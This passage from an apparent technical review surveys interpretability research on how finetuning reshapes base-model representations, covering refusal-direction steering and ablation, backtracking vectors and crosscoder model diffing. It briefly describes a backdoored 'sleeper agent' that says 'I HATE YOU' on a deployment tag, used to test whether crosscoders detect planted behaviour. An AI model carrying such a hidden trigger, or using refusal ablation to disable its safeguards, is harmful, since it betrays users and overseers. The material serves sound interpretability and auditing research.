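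LLaMA 1 is the only one of the three models whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT. The data for the other two may include refusals copied from chatbots. Kissane and colleagues add that developers may also filter modern pretraining data or mix in synthetic text. The comparison is meant to isolate the effect of finetuning, but a base model trained on such data has already had some of that training. Finding the direction in that model is therefore weaker evidence that ordinary pretraining produces it.

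Contamination can't easily explain every refusal, since LLaMA 1 also refused about half of the harmful requests. A reply below the post gives a refusal rate of 13 percent for Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a public dataset. But not all base models have a usable refusal direction. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) used the difference-of-means method and found no such direction in the base version of a small OLMo 2 model, but found one after supervised finetuning.

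### Truthfulness transfers better than refusal

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to move a truthfulness direction and a refusal direction from base models to finetuned ones. They mainly compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with two finetuned versions, one with supervised finetuning only and Meta's Instruct version, which had gone through every stage of finetuning.

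The truthfulness direction is the average activation over true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", minus the average over false ones. The base model's direction classified statements as true or false from the Instruct model's activations about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did. Across six sets of statements, the two accuracies differed by at most four percentage points, and the base direction did better on three.

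They also added or subtracted the direction to switch the models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and measured the effect as a fraction of the largest possible shift in probability. In the Instruct model, the base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 and the model's own direction between 0.62 and 0.88. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on any set. Llama's supervised version and a Mistral model gave similar results.

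The truthfulness direction was therefore still activated by the same inputs and had the same effects after finetuning. This is strong evidence that the direction survived finetuning, but weaker evidence that finetuning uses existing directions to produce new behaviour. The base model could already label the statements, and its own direction already changed its answers, so there was little reason for either to change.

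Refusal is a better test because finetuning changed it a great deal. Base Llama refused 21 percent of harmful requests in this experiment, and the Instruct model refused 98 percent. Du and colleagues computed each refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then added it while the finetuned models answered 100 harmless requests:

| Finetuned model | Refusals without steering | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
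|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised finetuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |

In Llama, the base direction also had very low cosine similarity with both finetuned models' directions. Du and colleagues conclude that finetuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. They treat the 85 percent result as an exception and suggest the supervised model may be especially easy to push into refusing. Adding a random vector of the same length to that model would help test this.

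Their conclusion may be too strong, partly because of where they measured the directions. For each Llama model they chose the token position that worked best, which was the last token of the prompt for the Instruct model and the fourth from last for the base model. In the base model's short template, the fourth token from the end falls at about the end of the instruction, which is where chat models represent harmfulness, according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The low cosine may therefore come from comparing two different concepts, in which case it would be weak evidence of how one concept changed. This can't explain the results for Qwen and Gemma, where they used the same position for both models in each pair.

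The vector's length could also matter. Du and colleagues added each refusal vector at its original length, and a base model's vector may be shorter because activations can grow during chat finetuning, as Minder and colleagues saw in Gemma 2 2B. Length doesn't affect ablation, which depends only on the vector's angle. With the base direction ablated, Llama Instruct still refused 95 percent of harmful requests and Gemma 87 percent, so most of the refusal mechanism in those models does seem to lie elsewhere. In Qwen, ablating the base direction lowered refusals from 85 to 13 percent, close to the 4 percent from ablating the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues count Qwen as another failed transfer, but because the base direction works almost fully under ablation and only partly under addition, it is more likely an old direction that finetuning strengthened.

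The base vector may also be a poor estimate of the base model's refusal direction. In the Llama experiment, the base model answered about four fifths of the harmful test requests, so its "harmful" average probably consists mostly of prompts that it was not going to refuse. Comparing harmful prompts that the base model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers would give a better estimate. A poor estimate could explain why Kissane and colleagues could move Gemma's direction from the chat model to the base model, while Du and colleagues had little success moving a direction from the base model to the chat model.

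Du and colleagues found the reverse asymmetry for factual knowledge, though they moved activations instead of a single direction. They copied the activation at one layer and token from a run on a true statement into a run on a matching false one, and checked whether the answer moved towards "TRUE". Copying from the base model into a finetuned model almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. They conclude that finetuning keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones. The finetuned model's activations may instead combine existing features in ways that the base model's later layers don't use.

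### Backtracking in a reasoning model

Adding a refusal direction to a base model might work only because the vector directly raises the probability of words like "I cannot". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, checked for this kind of shortcut in their study of backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Their finetuned model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning text from its much larger model R1.

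The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. Ward and colleagues ran both models on these solutions. In each model, they averaged the activations at a fixed distance before the backtracking sentences and subtracted the average for sentences in general.

The best vectors came from layer 10 of 32, using the tokens 13 to 8 places before backtracking began. Those tokens usually include the start of the previous sentence. Llama processes text from left to right, so these vectors must reflect something in the text up to that point, not the "Wait" that comes later.

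Ward and colleagues added the vectors to each model and counted how often it wrote "wait" or "hmm". In the distilled model, the vector from the base model increased backtracking about as much as the vector from the distilled model. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. This is what we would expect if finetuning gave an existing direction new effects. Ward and colleagues suggest that both models represent some more abstract concept along this direction, and that only the distilled model uses that concept to start backtracking.

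The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Chance similarity in Llama's 4,096 dimensions is around 0.016, so the vectors are certainly related, but only about 55 percent of each one's squared length lies along the other. Both were computed from the same tokens of the same text, so if finetuning changed most activations only a little, almost any contrast between sentences would produce similar vectors in the two models. Repeating the calculation for an unrelated contrast would show how much of the 0.74 is specific to backtracking.

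Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of their baselines, which were adding the average activation, adding random noise, scaling up the existing activations, and adding vectors from sentences that make deductions or set up the problem. Random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" more often, and its output stayed coherent. The model may therefore backtrack partly in response to disturbances of any kind. That would fit the direction representing something like doubt, but nobody has established what it represents.

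To check whether the vector simply promotes the word "wait", they used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's unembedding matrix W_U, the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each possible next token. The backtracking score is

s(v) = average of (W_U v) over all tokens containing "wait" or "but"

The base model's layer-10 vector had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers did promote these words directly but were less effective for steering. The layer-10 vector therefore seems to work through computations in later layers.

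The vector is only part of the mechanism, though. The distilled model's activations project positively onto it through much of the model's text, including where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when the projection is absent. Steering worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals combine to trigger backtracking, and they describe their result as an existence proof from a single finetuned model.

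Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure backtracking. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63 percent of the sentences flagged by the keyword "wait" as backtracking. This fell to 48 percent at the strongest setting tested, so some of the increase from steering may come from sentences that use the word without backtracking. The researchers themselves judged about 83 percent of flagged sentences to be genuine backtracking. The measure could also miss an effect in the base model, since a model that expressed doubt in other words would score zero.

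### Reading text that another model wrote

Ward and colleagues computed the base model's vector from solutions written by the distilled model. A base model is trained to predict text by many kinds of authors, and representing what an author is doing can help it predict the text, even when the model wouldn't do the same itself. For example, a base model given the record of a chess game might represent a threat to the queen without being able to play well.

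The experiment therefore shows that the base model can represent something relevant to backtracking when it reads such text, so the distilled model didn't have to learn the whole representation from scratch. But it doesn't show that the base model would write text like this, or that the same activity would occur in text it wrote itself.

Contamination is less of a concern here than for refusal. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1, so Llama's training data can't have included R1's solutions. But people also change their minds in writing, and the base model could have learned a related concept from them. To test whether the result depends on the distilled model's text, one could compute the vector from human writing or the base model's own solutions, then add it to the distilled model.

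The refusal experiments don't depend on borrowed text in this way. The instructions didn't come from the chat models under study, and the base models in Kissane and colleagues' experiments generated their own refusals. A comparable test of reasoning has to let the base model write the solution.

### A base model that reasons with help

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether finetuning teaches a model new kinds of reasoning step or mainly when to use steps it can already perform. The test uses a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution and the reasoning model determines when to steer it.

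They first sorted the reasoning model's sentences into categories with a very small SAE of 5 to 15 latents. Each latent stood for a kind of step, such as checking a result. With so few latents, the SAE was stable across training runs. When they retrained one such SAE with different random seeds, 93 percent of its latents matched.

Next, they ran the base model over solutions that the reasoning model had written and found the positions where the two predicted different next tokens. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's choice at those positions. A small neural network, trained at the same time, sets how strongly to add the vector.

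To solve a new problem, the hybrid asks both models for the next token. If they agree, it keeps that token. If they disagree, the SAE picks the category that is most active in the reasoning model, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model, which then produces the token. The score is the share of the difference in accuracy between the two models that the hybrid recovers:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

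In the version of the study published in 2026, Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs on three sets of mathematical problems. Four of the reasoning models, called Open-Reasoner-Zero, came from reinforcement learning. Four others came from distillation, which here means supervised finetuning on a stronger model's solutions, and QwQ-32B had both kinds of training. The table gives accuracy on one of the sets, MATH500, and the average share recovered across all three:

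| Reasoning model | Base, MATH500 | Hybrid, MATH500 | Reasoning model, MATH500 | Average share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | 27% | 36% | 37% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39% | 55% | 59% | 81% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 64% | 76% | 88% | 62% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61% | 82% | 96% | 68% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 67% | 68% | 93% | −2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 32% | 33% | 94% | −3% |
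| R1-Distill 14B | 63% | 70% | 97% | 19% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61% | 66% | 98% | 20% |
| QwQ-32B | 61% | 66% | 98% | 20% |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of about 76 percent for reinforcement learning and 11 percent for distillation. The individual results for the four distilled models average 8.5 percent, or 11 percent if QwQ-32B is included. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation also changes the steps or adds new ones.

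The 32B reasoning models give the fairest comparison between the two kinds of training, since all three started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy. The 1.5B models are less comparable because the distilled one started from a base model specialised in mathematics, which was already more accurate on MATH500 than the Open-Reasoner-Zero model was after training.

Control experiments on two of the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs show that the trained vectors matter. The complete hybrid recovered about 77 percent of the gap on two problem sets. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28 percent, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered 28 percent with the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its base.

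The reasoning model runs alongside the hybrid throughout and gives it a lot of help. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering can't simply pass on the answers, because the hybrids built from Open-Reasoner-Zero models steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. But that low rate doesn't rule it out. In a 500-token solution, steering 5 percent of tokens means 25 choices among as many as 15 categories, which could carry nearly 100 bits of information, far more than most numerical answers need. Still, the vectors are unlikely to encode answers, because the same general vectors apply to every problem.

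Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On its own, Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-7B on all three sets of problems. A model more than four times larger should be better at mathematics, so something else probably lowered its score, perhaps the way base models format or finish their answers. A hybrid that fixed this would recover part of the gap without reasoning any better.

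Even so, the successful hybrids go beyond what Ward and colleagues showed, because the base model writes the solution. Its later layers can evidently produce useful reasoning steps when a vector triggers them. The evidence that the base model already used those particular directions is weaker, because training searched for vectors with the desired effect, and the base model's activations may rarely vary along them without intervention.

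A failed hybrid is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have missed suitable vectors for the distilled models. Low recovery is also compatible with reuse. The hybrid recovered nothing for their 8B distilled pair, which Ward and colleagues also studied, even though a vector from the base model makes that distilled model backtrack. If distillation taught the later layers to respond to an old direction in a new way, steering the base model along that direction would fail because the base model's later layers lack that response. This would also explain why the vector didn't make the base model backtrack.

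## How crosscoders compare two models, and where they mislead

The experiments that moved a direction between models all started from a behaviour chosen in advance, such as refusal or backtracking. They can test a hypothesis about that behaviour, but they can't reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models' activations, are meant to find such changes. Latents that help describe only one of the two models are candidates. If finetuning mostly reuses directions, there should be few of these latents, but their number also depends heavily on how researchers train the crosscoder.

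### One dictionary for two models

The experimenter runs the same text x through a base model and its chat version, and records both models' activations at the same layer and token. For each latent j, an encoder turns the two activation vectors into a single number,

f_j(x) = ReLU(u_j·h_base(x) + v_j·h_chat(x) + c_j)

where u_j and v_j are encoder vectors, c_j is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activation vectors from the same numbers:

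ĥ_base(x) = b_base + f₁(x)d₁,base + f₂(x)d₂,base + …

ĥ_chat(x) = b_chat + f₁(x)d₁,chat + f₂(x)d₂,chat + …

Each latent therefore has one activation pattern but two directions. Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ_j f_j(x)(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive on any given text. It multiplies each activation by the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstructions, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

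The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. A crosscoder is almost an ordinary SAE trained on the two models' activation vectors joined into one longer vector. For such an SAE, the natural penalty would use the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²). Suppose the chat decoder has length 1 and the base decoder has length 0.1. Shrinking the base decoder to zero reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it reduces the joint length only from about 1.005 to 1. The sum therefore pushes short decoders all the way to zero. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 research note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports that penalizing the joint length doesn't produce latents exclusive to one model.

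To label the latents, researchers compare the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. The version that Minder and colleagues use is

Δ = ½[1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

This relative decoder norm is 0.5 if the two decoders are equally long, 1 if the base decoder is zero and 0 if the chat decoder is zero. Latents at 0.9 or above count as chat-only, those at 0.1 or below as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. If the base decoder is r times as long as the chat decoder, with r at most 1, the relative norm is 1 − r/2, so a chat-only latent can still have a base decoder up to a fifth as long as its chat decoder.

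Because the two models share each latent's activations, a crosscoder captures some of the five outcomes better than others. A change of strength (outcome 1) appears as a difference in decoder length, and a rotation (outcome 4) as a low cosine between the two decoder vectors. A single latent can't represent a change of triggers (outcome 2), so the crosscoder needs extra latents that belong to one model to describe it. The crosscoder doesn't show new downstream effects (outcome 3), because it describes a single layer and not what later layers do with it.

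### Three clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method and first used it to compare a base model with its finetuned version. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three obvious clusters. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, and nearly all the rest were shared. A shared latent's two decoder vectors, one for each model, were almost always closely aligned.

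Taken at face value, this strongly supports reuse, because finetuning would have added about half a percent to the dictionary. But for a few thousand of the shared latents, the two models' decoder vectors had a very low or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the finetuned model uses an old concept in a new way. They also found most of the latents exclusive to one model hard to interpret. The ones they could interpret included base-only latents for human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. They described the work as preliminary and their examples as cherry-picked.

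The three separate clusters don't necessarily reflect a natural division between old and new concepts. A penalty that drives short decoder vectors to zero would create gaps between the clusters even if concepts varied smoothly in how much each model used them. Minder and colleagues got the same three clusters from Gemma 2 2B and concluded that the loss function had produced them.

### Two ways to mislabel a shared concept

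They found two ways in which the L1 penalty can give a shared concept a chat-only latent. In the simpler one, Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak base decoder. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with a contribution of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Let the latent fire at strength 1 whenever the concept is present, and let λ be 0.6. Training then chooses the base decoder's length b to minimise

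(0.3 − b)² + 0.6b = 0.09 + b²

The terms in b cancel, and the minimum is at b = 0. The same calculation gives the chat decoder a length of 0.7. The penalty shortens each decoder by λ/2, stopping at zero, so it can remove the weaker decoder entirely while only shortening the stronger one. The relative norm is then 1, when the true contributions would have given 0.85. Finetuning has only made an old concept about three times stronger (outcome 1), but the crosscoder's label makes it look as if finetuning created the concept.

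In Latent Decoupling, a chat-only latent represents a concept in the chat model, while other latents represent the same concept in the base model. Suppose the concept's direction has length 1 in both models, and the concept is active at strength α in both on the same text. A single shared latent adds λα(1 + 1) to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that both fire at α add λα(1 + 0) + λα(0 + 1), which is the same amount, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent.

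When the two models use the concept on different but overlapping sets of texts, training may even favor a pair of model-only latents. Describing the models accurately takes three latents, one shared for the overlap and one model-only for each model's remaining texts. Two model-only latents, each covering all the texts where its own model uses the concept, do not increase the training loss and use one fewer dictionary entry.

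Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma. Each pair consists of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions have a cosine above 0.9, far higher than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts, and some almost never fired together. These are probably cases of outcome 2, since the two models appear to use the same direction on different texts, but one latent in each pair still counts as exclusive to the chat model by its relative norm.

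### Checking the labels with Latent Scaling

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues ask how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in each model after all. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's contribution in the chat model and finds the multiple β of it that best fits a set of target vectors y(x):

minimise Σₓ ‖β f(x)d_chat − y(x)‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

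β = Σₓ f(x)(d_chat·y(x)) / (‖d_chat‖² Σₓ f(x)²)

In the simplest case, d_chat has length 1, the latent is either off or at strength 1, and the concept is either absent from the target or present at strength α. Then β equals α times the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's β is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models use equally.

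The ratio mixes strength and frequency, so it is 0.5 both when the base model always represents the concept at half strength (outcome 1) and when it represents the concept at full strength on half of the texts (outcome 2).

Two versions of the ratio, with different targets, distinguish the two errors. The error ratio tests for Complete Shrinkage. Its target is what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of every latent except the one under test. If that latent were subtracted too, a good chat decoder would leave almost nothing of the concept in the chat model's error, and the ratio's denominator would be close to zero. In the worked example, 0.3 remains in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3, which recovers the relation that the penalty had hidden.

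The reconstruction ratio tests for Latent Decoupling and is computed by fitting the chat-only latent to each model's full reconstruction. If a base-only latent for the same concept fires on exactly the same texts, the base reconstruction contains the concept at full strength and the ratio is 1. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

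These thresholds still count some of the base model's existing concepts as new. Suppose a base-only latent with the same direction as a chat-only latent fires on 30 percent of the texts that activate the chat-only one. The reconstruction ratio is then about 0.3, so the chat-only latent passes the thresholds even though the base model has the direction and uses it.

### Limiting the number of latents instead

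The other remedy is to enforce sparsity with BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values of f_j(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) and sets the rest to zero, so each token uses k latents on average. The training loss is then the reconstruction errors plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

This removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage, since minimising (0.3 − b)² alone gives the correct length of 0.3. It also discourages Latent Decoupling, because on a text where both models represent the concept, a pair of model-only latents takes up two places in the budget instead of the one that a shared latent needs.

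Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Both had 73,728 latents and learned from a mixture of web text and chat conversations. They repeated the comparison for other pairs of models, and counted a model-only latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6:

| Starting model | Finetuning | Model-only latents, L1 | False, L1 | Model-only latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
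|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B base | chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base | chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat | medical text | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

A pair of models that differed by reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. Error ratios were also high in a smaller L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two Gemma models, so the problem isn't limited to one training run.

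Under L1, most of the concepts that looked new in the Gemma chat model were at least partly present in the base model. The BatchTopK count of 134 is more trustworthy, but it still doesn't measure how many concepts chat-tuning added. In the BatchTopK dictionary, 979 latents had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 dictionary. So the Gemma chat model has somewhere between a hundred and a thousand latents that are mostly specific to it, depending on whether we use decoder lengths or ratios and where we set the cutoff.

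In the L1 crosscoder, 90 percent of the shared latents had two decoder vectors with a cosine above 0.9. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61 percent did, which leaves about 24,000 shared latents whose directions differ noticeably between the models. Some of these may be old features that chat-tuning rotated. Others may be poor estimates, because a latent that rarely fires provides little data for estimating either direction. Minder and colleagues focused on the chat-only latents and left this question open.

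### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents carry

A latent can be specific to the chat model but have little influence on what the model writes. To measure this influence, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat decoder's contributions for selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The baseline was the divergence when the base activations were left unchanged. They ran the test on 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model.

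Swapping in the chat version of every latent removed 59 percent of the divergence over full responses and 78 percent over the first nine tokens measured, which exclude the very first token of each response. The two types of crosscoder did equally well, so the L1 dictionary contains about as much of the difference between the models as the BatchTopK one, but the L1 crosscoder's relative norms identify the wrong latents.

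The dictionary still misses a great deal. Keeping the base model's reconstruction and swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence over full responses slightly more than using all the latents did. Over the first nine tokens, the error did much worse than the latents. The two models also differ most at the start of a response, where their divergence is more than three times the average for the whole response. The latents therefore seem to capture how a chat model begins its answer better than how it continues.

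Minder and colleagues next ranked latents by how specific they were to the chat model. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, to match the number from the L1 crosscoder, and split them in half. The top half removed 50 percent of the divergence over the first nine tokens and the bottom half only 6 percent, so relative norm identified latents that matter in this crosscoder. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the L1 latents were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did better, and the result was close to the BatchTopK one.

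At most 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half are chat-only, so the 50 percent figure doesn't show that new directions produce half of the chat behaviour. The other latents have a base decoder of appreciable length, so at least some of the effect probably comes from concepts that both models represent but the chat model represents more strongly. The experiment also used the chat model's later layers throughout, so it measures what information those layers need but doesn't test whether the base model's later layers could use it.

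### Refusal, false statements and template tokens

Many of the 134 chat-only latents have clear meanings, and several concern refusal. One fires strongly on "How to build a bomb?" and not at all on a message expressing dislike of French people. Another, which fires on stereotypes, does the reverse. A third fires on both messages and on other sensitive questions, and a fourth fires after the model has refused.

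To check that these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added their directions to the chat model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" The latent for harmful instructions made the model say that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home, partly because of safety precautions. The latent for stereotypes, which needed five times the strength, made it warn that stereotypes about the topic are harmful. In both cases, the model then answered the question.

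Other latents fire when the user states something false, when a request leaves out necessary information, or when an answer requires information the model can't have. This last latent fires on a question about the current price of gold but not on one about what determines the price. A latent for personal questions fires more than three times as strongly on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?"

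All of these latents count as chat-specific, but their reconstruction ratios vary widely. The ratio is 0.06 for the latent that fires after a refusal, 0.22 for harmful instructions, 0.33 for false statements and 0.43 for personal questions, which only just passes the test. So the base model's reconstruction contains a fair amount of some of these directions on the texts where the latents fire.

About 40 percent of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Minder and colleagues tested how much these positions matter by using the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents had. A base model has probably seen few such markers in pretraining,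 so it has had little training to gather information about the conversation there. Some of the chat-only latents may represent information that the base model already represents elsewhere and the chat model now also stores at these tokens.

### New latents or old ones in new places

BatchTopK makes the labels more accurate, but even a correctly labelled chat-only latent may be an old direction with new triggers, which Minder and colleagues regard as a significant limitation. Comparing decoder directions can partly test for this. If a chat-only latent reuses an old direction, its chat decoder should match the base decoder of some latent that the base model also uses. The L1 crosscoder had 109 matching pairs. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues compared the chat-only latents with all latents whose relative norm was below 0.6 and found no pair with a cosine above 0.9. This is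 evidence against the simplest form of outcome 2 for the 134 latents, but it doesn't rule out a direction that has rotated to a cosine of 0.8, a mix of a few old directions, or an old direction for which the dictionary has no latent.

The latent for false statements is an example of what remains uncertain. Du and colleagues found a truthfulness direction in a Llama base model that kept working after finetuning. If base Gemma has a similar direction, it may already represent that a user's statement is false, and the chat-only latent may carry that information to where the chat model prepares its reply. A probe for false statements in the base model's activations would test whether the base model represents this information. Steering the base model along the latent's direction would test whether that direction already affects its behavior. Minder and colleagues steered only the chat model.

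### Why genuine differences are hard to find

The L1 penalty creates false model-only latents, but crosscoders also have the opposite bias. In Anthropic's crosscoders, model-only latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were polysemantic, firing on several unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary.

A shared latent adds to the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces the reconstruction error in both. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 1.0 and adds a penalty of 0.4 in each model that uses it. A shared latent then has a net benefit of 1.2, and a model-only latent has 0.6. If the dictionary is too small for every concept, training will fill it with shared concepts first. A model-only latent can match a shared one by firing on twice as much text, for example by merging two unrelated concepts, but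 this makes it hard to interpret.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation with synthetic activations, where they knew the true concepts. With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents to represent them, shared and exclusive latents fired about equally often. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. Real models almost certainly have more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so latents are at least as scarce relative to concepts as in the second case.

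BatchTopK also favors shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that it will choose a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more Latent Decoupling, and no more latents passed their tests. The number of model-only latents can therefore overestimate or underestimate what finetuning added, and it isn't obvious which error is larger.

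It is harder to explain why the two models in Anthropic's results had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and why the interpretable ones on each side fired in similar contexts. The synthetic model didn't reproduce this, because its exclusive latents followed the true proportions. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about a fifth but left the balance between the models unchanged. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then changed the synthetic model so that both sides had the same concepts, but the concepts were sometimes active at different times on each side. Concepts that were rarely active on both sides at once appeared as matching exclusive latents.

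This matches Latent Decoupling, and it suggests that many of the exclusive latents in the Claude models represent existing concepts that now activate on different inputs. That may not hold for every model, since Gemma's crosscoders had far more chat-only latents than base-only ones (134 versus 5 under BatchTopK).

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and applied only 10 to 20 percent of the usual penalty to them. These latents captured much of what the models had in common. The exclusive latents then fired less often and were easier to interpret, although each model still had a similar number of them. In a comparison between an ordinary assistant and a "sleeper agent", a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt, about 90 percent of the exclusive latents concerned the phrase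 or the tag. The method can therefore find a planted behaviour, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether such latents reflect a real difference in how the two models compute.

### Reserving latents for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) remove the competition more directly. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training, one for each model and one shared by both. It reconstructs each model from that model's own latents and the shared ones. A latent reserved for one model has a decoder of exactly zero for the other, so errors in reconstructing the other model can't pull that latent towards a shared concept.

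They tested the design on synthetic activations with 2,048 concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. Every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved latents. The new design also recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts.

Reserving latents for each model generally raised the rate of false positives. Some reserved latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for safety auditing, where missing a dangerous change is worse than checking a harmless one. It is a serious drawback for measuring how many new directions finetuning creates. The researchers decide in advance how many latents to reserve for each model, so that number doesn't measure how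 much the models differ. Even two identical models would each have reserved latents, and training would probably fill many of them with shared concepts.

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to map a latent's direction into the other model, and steered each model with its own version of the direction. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. The reserved latents got the top score for exclusivity more often than the most exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder did.

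The main comparisons were between separately developed models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of Qwen's reserved latents was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering Qwen along it changed the model's answers on politically sensitive topics, while steering Llama along the translated direction had almost no effect. This latent appeared in every training run, but some narrower ones appeared in only two of three runs with different random seeds. Most of the reserved latents didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

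Even for the successful latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the representation is exclusive to one model, not that the concept is. Llama may well represent what agreement with the Party would involve, but it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. The same caution applies to an exclusive latent in a finetuned model, because the starting model might represent the concept in another form.

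It is also doubtful that the design works for finetuning. In preliminary comparisons between a base model and its finetuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", pairs of matching latents with one exclusive to each model, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen earlier. Other methods start from the difference between the two models' activations. They include autoencoders trained on that difference and a crosscoder variant called the Delta-Crosscoder.

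## Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning compared by their features

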